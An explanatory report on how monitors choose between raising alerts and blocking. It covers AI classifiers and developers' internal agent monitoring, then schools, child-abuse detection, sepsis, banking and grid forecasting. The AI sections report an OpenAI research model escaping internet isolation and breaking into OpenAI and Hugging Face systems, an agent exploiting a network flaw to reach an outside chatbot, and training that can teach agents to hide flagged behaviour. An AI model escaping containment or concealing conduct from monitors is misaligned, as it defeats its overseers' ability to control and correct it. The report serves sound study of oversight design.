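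### Answering with a less capable model

A chatbot service can also answer a flagged request with a weaker model. After a false positive, the user still gets an answer, though it may be worse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company used this approach when it released Claude Fable 5, a model that could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. At first, Anthropic's classifier flagged almost every biology question and sent it to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false positives, but the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

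In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research with both harmless and harmful uses, but the company gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't judge how much the change weakened detection.

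Users need to know when the switch happens. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar system for later models. The system shows a notice when it switches and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false positive can affect many later answers. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

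The weaker model is a poor substitute for some users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to an older model. A fallback also doesn't suit every kind of misuse. For example, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning instead of passing them to a weaker model.

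### Blocking at the fewest points

An operator may be able to stop a multi-step attack by blocking one or two of its steps instead of disconnecting the whole machine. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents PROVX, a tool that looks for those steps. It works on a provenance graph, a map of which programs on a computer started other programs, opened files or contacted outside addresses. After a detector flags part of the graph, PROVX searches for the smallest set of links whose removal would make the detector classify that part as harmless.

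Trying every combination of links would take too long, so PROVX gives each link a weight between 0 (cut) and 1 (kept). It then adjusts the weights gradually to lower the probability of attack while keeping changes to the graph small. Analysts receive a short list of the links that matter most, and they can choose its length.

In one example, a malicious browser extension launched a program that contacted the attacker's server and searched the computer for sensitive information. The researchers tried removing several links that did not clear the alert. It cleared when they removed both the link between the extension and the computer's command shell and the link between the extension and the program it launched. Blocking those two interactions would disturb the user far less than isolating the computer.

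On average, the simulated cuts cleared 45.74% of alerts. This measures only how the detector responded, and a real attacker might continue by another route. The test also erased information about the programs and files at both ends of each link, which is a larger change than blocking the link. And the business may need a link that matters to the detector. For these reasons, Wu and colleagues present the list as guidance for analysts, not as a policy for automatic blocking.

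## How AI developers divide alerts from blocks

AI developers monitor for misuse by customers, such as an attempt to plan a cyberattack or develop a weapon, and for misbehaviour by their own AI agents, such as breaking a restriction to finish a task. If a monitor wrongly flags a customer for misuse, that customer loses an answer or an account. If it wrongly flags an internal agent, the developer itself loses some computing time or an employee has to restart a task. The developer can usually ask that employee whether the flag was right.

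### OpenAI's first internal monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full record of each session, including the agent's commands and written reasoning. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes after the agent finished, so it could raise an alert but was too late to block any of the agent's actions.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had been running for five months and had checked tens of millions of sessions. None reached the highest severity level, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. That is about seven alerts a day, from at most about 1 session in 20,000, so a small team could read them all.

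Many of the 1,000 alerts came from staff deliberately testing the agents, so the total can't be read as a count of misbehaviour. Those tests may still have been useful to the reviewers, in the same way as planted attacks.

The monitor also flagged every problem that employees had reported through other channels, and found some that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a subtle problem. The number of reports also matters, because catching all of, say, 20 would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

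By the cost formula, an alert that arrives after all the harm is done is never the best response. A late alert still made sense here because the same model is used in many later sessions, so finding a problem once can prevent it from recurring. The worst cases found were also only moderately severe. A faster monitor would be more useful for security, and SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that it could eventually check actions before an agent takes them.

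### Four automatic layers, then a person

By October 2026, OpenAI had several monitors working in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in this order:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which score a model's internal activity.
- Layer 1 is a reviewer, which is itself a model.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.
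- People then respond, with the aim of intervening before an incident gets worse.

This extends the two-stage designs described earlier, and the same arithmetic applies if each layer passes on only the sessions it flags as suspicious. The table uses invented figures for 10 million sessions, 100 of them harmful. Each layer passes on 95% of the harmful sessions it receives and 10% of the harmless ones.

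| Stage | Harmless sessions received | Harmful sessions received |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Model reviewer | 1,000,000 | 95 |
| Investigating agent | 100,000 | 90 |
| Automated investigation | 10,000 | 86 |
| People | 1,000 | 81 |

People would receive about 1,080 alerts, of which 7.5% would be real. Each layer in this example has a likelihood ratio of only 9.5, but together they reduce 10 million sessions to a number that people can read. The slow and expensive layers also process only a small part of the traffic. But four layers that each miss 5% of harmful sessions together miss 19%. If each missed only 1%, the total would be about 4%, so a developer with this many layers should set low flagging thresholds for the early ones.

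Sessions that no layer flags are the hardest to learn about. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are realistic but include only problems someone noticed. Simulated attacks can cover new kinds of misbehaviour but may not resemble what a real model would do. An audit of ordinary traffic can find both false positives and misses, but needs a very large sample if misbehaviour is rare.

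OpenAI also addresses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do. If a flag lowers an agent's reward during training, the training can favour agents that hide the flagged behaviour as well as agents that stop it. A block could have the same effect if it keeps the agent from finishing its task and earning the reward. An alert that only people see would not have this effect, which is a reason to prefer alerts regardless of the false-positive rate, but only when the flags affect training.

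### What stops a model during research

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the safeguards OpenAI relies on at each stage.

During research, OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and monitors everything they write. If the system detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically stops the work and calls security staff at the same time.

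An automatic stop is easier to justify here than in most of the earlier examples. A model in a sealed environment has no legitimate reason to reach the internet, so harmless activity should rarely trigger the monitor. The monitor also detects a connection, which is much easier to establish than someone's intentions. A mistaken stop wastes some of OpenAI's computing time but doesn't harm customers.

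OpenAI gives other reasons for being strict at this stage. The models haven't finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than customers do. OpenAI, for example, had 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves a huge number of actions that nobody reviews individually.

OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, an internal research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal service the model had been misusing became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model, and it now monitors nearly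 all use of its most advanced models, inside and outside the company.

On September 20, soon after the new monitoring began, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work did not stop until about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI has also built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works whether or not each researcher's program has an off switch. If the Control Room fails, the most advanced research models stop too. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from a temporary store of permissions, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

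That improvement would have made little difference on September 20. An agent that runs a command every three seconds, like the one CrowdStrike described, would run about 12 commands in 35 seconds, 300 in 15 minutes and 3,000 in two and a half hours. Nearly all the delay came between the start of the human review and the stop. The reviewers may have had good reasons to take their time, but an automatic stop until they decided would have removed most of the delay.

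People at OpenAI then decided to halt the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while staff looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. After the July incident, the company had also paused part of the training of a planned model for two weeks. Letting a monitor trigger a pause like that by itself would be unwise, since one false positive could lose the company many days of work. Stopping a single job is far less disruptive, and staff can restart it.

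### Agents that work for employees

Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets employees use it for their ordinary work, which gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. The company can no longer treat every outside connection as suspicious, because many are now part of the model's normal work.

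OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-review, which can block risky actions. It also uses the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in its public products. Monitors still check everything the models write, especially for attempts to take data out of the company or send confidential information to the wrong place.

Two systems therefore check an employee's agent. One can block individual actions and has to assess each one quickly. The other is a broader monitor that can review a whole session and reports to people.

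Anthropic also has several kinds of internal monitoring. Its February 2026 risk report, which assesses catastrophic risk from its AI systems, lists automatic offline monitoring of employees' use of Claude Code, monitoring of pull requests, security monitoring, and informal monitoring, in which staff notice problems during their work.

Claude Code's own classifier blocks individual actions, and the offline monitor reads the records afterwards. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, so a monitor can hold a bad one before it takes effect, even if the check takes several minutes. Holding a good change by mistake does little harm, because proposed changes often wait for review anyway.

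Checking pull requests is particularly useful because Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic accepts into its products, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's article on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the report for disclosing mistakes that Anthropic could have kept to itself, but his favourable view assumes that the company isn't leaving out the worst. A trust that oversees Anthropic can now demand an outside audit of these reports but, as The Next Web points out, has not done so. Nearly all the evidence about internal monitoring at both companies therefore comes from the companies themselves.

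### Why some filters refuse at once

Monitors of customers cover some people who may be trying to cause harm and many more who are not. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are a set of safeguards designed mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For models that need these protections, Anthropic lists "real-time classifier guards" and "offline monitoring" as separate measures. The real-time classifiers, whose latest published design is Constitutional Classifiers++, can stop an answer before the user reads it.

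The main reason to refuse a request before reviewing it is that an alert would come too late to prevent harm. Once someone has read instructions for making a weapon, a reviewer can't take them back. The operator therefore has to choose between refusing and doing nothing, and should refuse if the probability of harm exceeds B/(L + B), where B is the loss from a wrongful refusal and L is the loss from a harmful answer.

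L is the expected damage from one harmful answer, which is smaller than the damage from a successful attack because most people who get such an answer will never carry one out. If, for illustration, an attack would cost $100 billion and one answer raises its probability by one in a million, L is $100,000. If a wrongful refusal costs an ordinary user $5, the operator should refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being harmful. At a service where 100 of 10 million daily conversations are harmful, a filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless conversations would have a precision of about 1 in 1,100, well above that threshold.

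Better models can raise L. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, says that Astra is the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such models. Stronger safeguards make sense even if the monitor is no more accurate, because a flagged request could now do more damage.

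Anthropic recently changed one of its thresholds for new weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The company also loosened the biology safeguards on a public model during 2026. Its retrained biology classifier sent about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model, so some of the loosening may only have removed false positives.

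A filter can only block traffic that passes through it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were off during 133 million conversations with contractors. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured for Constitutional Classifiers++ on ordinary traffic, the filters would have refused about 66,000 of them. Most of those refusals would probably have been false positives, but with the filters off, no choice of threshold could have caught the harmful conversations. This is a good reason to use offline monitoring as well, since a developer that keeps the records can search them later for whatever the live filter missed.

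### Researchers who get refused

The $5 cost of a wrongful refusal is plausible for someone who asks an idle question about a virus, but far too low for a biologist who can't finish a project as a result. If a refusal costs the biologist $500, the operator should refuse only when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 200, 100 times the threshold for the ordinary user.

A low overall refusal rate can also hide a very high rate for biologists and security researchers. Suppose a service wrongly refuses 5,000 of its 10 million daily requests, or 0.05%. If half of those refusals fall on biologists and security researchers, who send 10,000 of the requests, the service wrongly refuses 25% of their requests and about 0.025% of everyone else's.

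Filters prevented some independent organisations from fully evaluating Claude Fable 5. Outsiders rely on these evaluators to learn what a model can do, so they also lose information when a filter obstructs an evaluation.

Developers can reduce these errors by treating some users differently. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to vetted specialists through two programmes, Daybreak for people who defend computer systems and Rosalind for the life sciences. Developers have reason to refuse vetted specialists less often, because vetting should lower the probability that a flagged request is harmful, and wrongly refusing a specialist does a lot of harm. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI counts these programmes among its safeguards because they limit which attackers can use the strongest capabilities.

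Vetting helps established researchers more than others. A student or independent security tester may be doing equally legitimate work but have no employer who can confirm it, so the stricter filter will still apply to them.

### Slower checks on customers

Some misuse is hard to recognise from a single request, so after releasing a model to the public, OpenAI adds investigations to its live filters. AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), and for misbehaviour by the model itself. 日本時事新聞 says one advantage is that investigators can combine information from several accounts.

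Requests that each look only slightly suspicious can add up to strong evidence of an attack, like the failed connections in a port scan. A live filter that reads one exchange at a time would miss this pattern, but an investigation can find it. Since the next step may be to close an account, it is worth having someone check for an innocent explanation first.

In October 2026, Anthropic described self-assessment, in which Claude rates each of its own conversations and gives it a priority for human review. In Anthropic's test, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those with high priority.

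These rates are good enough for sorting conversations but not for blocking them. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 10,000 of a service's 10 million daily conversations. Self-assessment would flag about 7,800 of these and nearly 100,000 others, so about 7% of its flags would match the classifier's. Blocking every flagged conversation would wrongly stop up to 100,000 a day, and reviewing them all would take thousands of people. But a small team can use the priorities to start with the most serious cases, where self-assessment misses only 6% of what the classifier finds.

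Anthropic compared self-assessment with a stronger classifier, not with confirmed cases of harm, so the 78% measures agreement between the two. The true detection rate could be higher or lower. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment flags 78% of those. Self-assessment would then catch at least 62% of harmful conversations, and up to 82% if it also flagged all the ones the classifier missed. In that case, some of the flags counted as false positives would be correct.

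If a user has convinced Claude that a harmful request is innocent, Claude may make the same mistake when it rates its own conversation, so its errors are less independent than those of a separate monitor. Comparing its ratings with a classifier's can reveal some of these errors, but people would have to check a sample of conversations to find the errors that both share. Anthropic already does something similar when it tests whether its models comply with its usage policy. Models grade the answers, and human review serves as "an additional check for accuracy", according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*.

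### When the customer keeps the conversations

Investigations like these need stored conversations. Some business customers have "zero-retention" agreements, under which the developer does not keep their data. A live filter can still check each request as it passes, but the developer cannot search past conversations for a pattern across several weeks.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic designed for these customers. The system, which entered public beta in November 2026, flags misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

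An arrangement of this kind could also leave the first review with the customer, which would make reviews more accurate. The customer knows which of its employees are security testers and which projects involve dangerous biology, and benign triggers are hard to recognise without such facts. The customer's reviewer can find out with one message, whereas the developer's reviewer would see only a suspicious conversation. Fewer outsiders would also read the customer's private work.

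If alerts go only to the customer, the person who receives them might be the employee misusing the model, and a company may prefer not to report its own staff. The developer would also lose some of its ability to connect attacks that use several customers' accounts, which is one of the main benefits of investigating centrally. A reasonable compromise would be to let the customer judge most flags but send the most serious ones to the developer as well. The customer would still have to agree in advance to share some data in those cases.

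### Which reasons matter most

If developers followed the rule that monitors with many false positives should only raise alerts, we would expect the monitors that block to flag much less than those that alert. The published rates don't follow this pattern:

| Monitor | Share flagged | What a flag does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2026 monitor | At most 0.005% of sessions | Alerts staff |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% of traffic | Refuses the request |
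| Auto-review in Codex | 0.07% of actions | Refuses the action |
| Claude Code's classifier | 0.4% of harmless actions | Refuses the action |
| Claude's self-assessment | About 1% of conversations | Sets a priority for review |

OpenAI's monitor alerted staff about a smaller share of events than any of the blocking systems stopped. The comparison is rough, because the units differ and a low flag rate doesn't guarantee high precision. Confidence limits how much a developer can block, and a filter that refused 1% of all conversations would annoy many people. But confidence doesn't explain why the rarest flags in the table led to an alert instead of a block.

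Timing explains more of the difference. The March monitor read sessions that had already ended, so it could not block anything in them. The three systems that refuse requests or actions can all prevent the harm, and they would be much less useful if they waited for a person. OpenAI's automatic stop for research models can also prevent harm.

User friction affects how a system blocks more than whether it blocks. Developers can accept a higher false-positive rate when the system refuses a single action or message instead of ending the session or closing the account. People decide whether to take more drastic steps, such as pausing a company's training for eleven days.

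Privacy concerns can favour either alerting or blocking. An automatic refusal can spare users from having a person read their conversations, but without a record of those conversations the developer cannot detect a slow attack or measure how often the filter is wrong. Giving customers both privacy and few wrongful refusals is difficult because someone has to read a sample of the refused requests to learn which were harmless.

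## Alerts in schools, child protection, hospitals, banks and energy

AI developers can often ask their own employees whether a flag was right. In other sectors, most flags concern a stranger, such as a student or a bank customer, and the organisation that runs the monitor bears little of the harm from a mistake.

### A gun alert at a Maryland school

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert Gun Detect, software that searches security-camera footage for objects that look like firearms. According to *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's staff first review any detection that scores above a threshold. If they pass it on, trained safety staff in the school district either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it.

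On October 20, 2025, the system flagged a student who was waiting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
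| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The officers came with guns drawn, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The Baltimore Banner reported a month later that the student was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Under the district's rules, only the safety staff decide what to do, and other administrators receive alerts "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image of the student's hand. Doing this on a phone can hide the message that cancels an alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had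 by then cleared the school grounds.

So the formal review worked, and took about two minutes. The harm came when someone outside the review acted on a copy of the alert. The cost formula for alerts omits this kind of harm, because it counts a false alert as harmful only if the reviewer confirms it. Suppose a dozen people receive each alert for information only, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of calling the police about an alert that has been cancelled. Over 1,000 false alerts, that would lead to about 12 needless police responses, even if the official reviewers never made a mistake.

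The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so everyone sees an alert in the same form. It also recommended training twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove this. Training should help, but sending the image only to people who may act on it would be more reliable, since a principal who never sees a cancelled alert can't pass it on.

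Almost all of the software's flags were false alarms, in that they didn't require a call to the police. Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a police call. Together, these figures mean that fewer than about 1 in 2,500 flags led to a justified call. Some of the other flags were still correct in a sense, because they showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. These figures don't measure how many real guns the cameras missed.

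Four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and several officials in November 2026. Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by the group that represents them, says they want damages and an order against using such systems until the county has adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts. Several details of the case are so far only allegations:

- that officers made all four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them
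- that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present
- that school officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", a passage that Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes from the complaint

If the 90% figure is right, the score is probably a poor measure of the chance that a gun is present, given how few alerts needed police. The complaint also says that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, a stronger claim than the inspector general made.

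Omnilert faces another lawsuit over the opposite error. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 alleges that the system was running and failed to detect the gun. No court has established this either, but the lawsuit shows why Omnilert can't just raise its threshold until the false alerts stop.

The student's family suspects that racial bias played a part in the Kenwood alert. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", and The Baltimore Banner explains that the software detects objects and does not consider a person's race or gender. That is weak evidence against bias, because a monitor can make more mistakes about one group without receiving race as an input. Checking for bias would require comparing the software's error rates across groups.

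### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

OpenAI has published such a comparison for a different monitor. In November 2026, it released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Platforms have long used hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images but can't recognise new ones. The classifier estimates whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse, and separately flags images that may be AI-generated. OpenAI developed it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse material in the United States, and offers it free to vetted organisations.

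OpenAI (2026) published the classifier with a model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance and limits. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls this rare in a field that relies on a handful of opaque classifiers. The card evaluates the classifier separately on stored data and on live traffic, and devotes a section to what precision means on live traffic.

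The separation matters because harmful cases are far more common in a test set than in real use, as with the benchmarks for AI agents. A classifier that catches 80% of abuse images and flags 0.1% of harmless ones would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half abuse images, but only about 7% on a platform where 1 upload in 10,000 shows abuse.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct. This would help reviewers, who would see about half as many images, and people whose innocent family photos would no longer reach a reviewer. But the chance that a flag is correct could rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, and those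 would call for very different responses.

Three companies that tested the classifier early also reported results, but each measured something different. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is the precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban, a share that depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a true-positive rate. To know its own precision, an organisation will have to measure it on its own uploads.

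If a false flag led straight to a report, an innocent person could face a police investigation for one of the most stigmatised crimes. Having a person check flags before a report is sent can reduce this risk. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. ROOST benefits from this condition because it makes a free tool for both jobs. Having a way to review flags also doesn't mean reviewing every one. Runway, which makes AI video tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that its staff manually review all flagged content and report whatever they confirm, which led to 516 reports in 2025.

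Human review doesn't remove every error. Hill (2022) described in *The New York Times* how Google flagged a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin at a nurse's request. Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. The image was a benign trigger, but it didn't show the nurse's request that explained it.

OpenAI responds automatically when the consequences are milder. If a user tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT, OpenAI interrupts the attempt with a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. A mistaken pause locks the user out for a day, so OpenAI can tolerate many more mistaken pauses than mistaken reports.

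OpenAI says its experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it, so they can't catch what the classifier misses. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the misses are uneven across racial groups. The classifier caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high as for the other groups.

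Some of the gap may come from the test images or how people tagged them, and US racial categories do not measure how a person looks. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that other developers publish no such figures, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause. That seems right, because an overall true-positive rate would not have shown the problem.

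### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if they receive antibiotics early. Many hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk from the electronic health record and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score is high. The clinician can then examine the patient and learn much more than they would from rereading the alert. A false alert takes up staff time and may lead to blood tests or antibiotics that the patient doesn't need.

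The best-known external test went badly. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked a model from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
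| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and flagged 17% of other patients, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Its precision was 12%, not much above the 7% of all stays that involved sepsis.

Clinicians had also noticed many of those cases themselves. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics for sepsis. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert could plausibly have sped up. Precision alone makes the model look better than this, because it counts an alert as correct even when doctors already knew about the sepsis.

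Epic has since revised its model, and other systems have done better. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied an alert system called TREWS at five hospitals, looking at patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. But the researchers did not randomize which alerts were confirmed quickly. Staff may have confirmed alerts faster when a case was clearer or the ward was quieter, and either could affect survival.

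Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared outcomes at two San Diego emergency departments before and after the departments introduced another model, COMPOSER. Deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. Other changes over the same period could explain some of that fall.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025) gives firmer evidence from a randomised trial of 60,055 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The screening system ran on every ward from the start but at first hid its alerts, much like a monitor in shadow mode. The researchers then switched the alerts on at different wards in random order. After adjustment, patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts.

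This alert fired when a patient met at least two of three simple criteria, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and used no machine learning. About 15% of patients on the wards with visible alerts triggered it. A crude monitor with many false positives can evidently save lives if each alert prompts someone to check a patient who may be deteriorating for any reason. The trial also recorded more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotic treatment, so the extra attention probably did some harm.

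Letting hospital software automatically order antibiotics for every patient it flags would make little sense, because at the precision Wong and colleagues measured, seven in eight of those patients would not have sepsis. A clinician is usually a few minutes away and sepsis develops over hours, so waiting for a clinician to review the alert loses little of its benefit.

### Card fraud and money laundering

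Banks use monitors both to alert and to block. When someone pays by card, the bank has a fraction of a second to accept or decline, which is too short for a person to review the payment. If the bank accepts a fraudulent payment, the money or the goods may be gone within minutes.

Successful fraud is rare. It made up 0.031% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023, according to the *2024 Report on Payment Fraud* (European Banking Authority and European Central Bank, 2024). Attempted fraud is more common, because this figure excludes fraud that the banks stopped.

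*Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) gives two often-repeated figures on card fraud. Only about one in five payments that banks treat as fraud is fraudulent, and about one in six customers has had a valid payment declined in the past year. Both estimates come from a 2015 report by the market research company Javelin, so they are neither recent nor official.

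Even so, declining payments at 20% precision can be sensible. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs $200 and a wrongful decline costs $5, because the customer only has to confirm the payment by text message and try again. By the cost rule, the bank should decline any payment whose chance of fraud is above about 2.4%. If the customer is stranded abroad without another card and a wrongful decline costs $100, the threshold rises to 33%.

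European rules also let the response depend on the amount. Banks normally have to ask for a second proof of identity when someone pays online. Under technical standards from 2018, a payment provider may skip this for payments that look low-risk, provided that its overall fraud rate for such payments is low enough:

| Card payment of up to | Highest permitted fraud rate | Average fraud per payment at both limits |
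|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The rate has to be lower when more money is at stake, which is consistent with the cost rule. The check is a hold that the customer can end in seconds, and the customer knows better than any analyst whether the payment is genuine.

Money-laundering monitors flag patterns such as many cash deposits just below a reporting limit. Their alerts go to investigators, who study the customer's history and decide whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. In the United States, banks generally have 30 days to file after detecting facts that may warrant a report.

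The common claim that 90% or 95% of these alerts are false positives comes mostly from banks, consultants and companies that sell monitoring software. One of the better-documented figures comes from *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 US banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 96% of alerts did not lead to a report.

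This 96% is the share of alerts that investigators dismissed, not the monitors' false-positive rate, which must be far lower. Some of the dismissed alerts may have concerned real laundering, and a report doesn't prove a crime. At the median bank in the survey, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. If that share held for all 19 banks, law enforcement would have followed up on about 1 alert in 600.

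Official statistics can't settle the matter because they count reports, not the alerts behind them. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US agency that collects these reports, received 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023. Neither that number nor its growth measures how many alerts banks dismissed or how much laundering they missed.

The banks in the survey also had a reason to stress the burden, because their association was lobbying to change the rules. They reported spending a total of about $2.4 billion on this work, which would be $150 per alert if all of it had gone to reviewing alerts.

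Because so few alerts lead to further action, automatic blocks would stop a great deal of legitimate business. They would also be less useful than declining a card payment, because much of the money has usually moved by the time a pattern is visible, and a sudden block warns a launderer that someone is watching. Investigators often learn more by leaving the account open, and US law forbids banks to tell customers about a report. An innocent customer is unlikely to notice the alert itself, but a stranger may read through months of their payments, and a bank that loses patience may close the account without giving a reason.

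### Tampering with electricity forecasts

Power companies forecast demand to decide how much electricity to buy or generate. An attacker who alters meter readings can distort the forecast. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defence that acts automatically at one point and waits for people at another.

The automatic part runs at local control centres, where an industry standard allows only 16 milliseconds for some control messages. A detector checks each batch of meter readings. If it rejects a batch, the system searches the same customer's history for a similar clean period and uses it to filter out suspicious fluctuations. The repaired readings then go into the forecast. If nothing in the history is similar enough, the system uses a simple forecast that assumes recent demand will continue. Detection and repair together took about 8 milliseconds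 on average and never more than 14.5.

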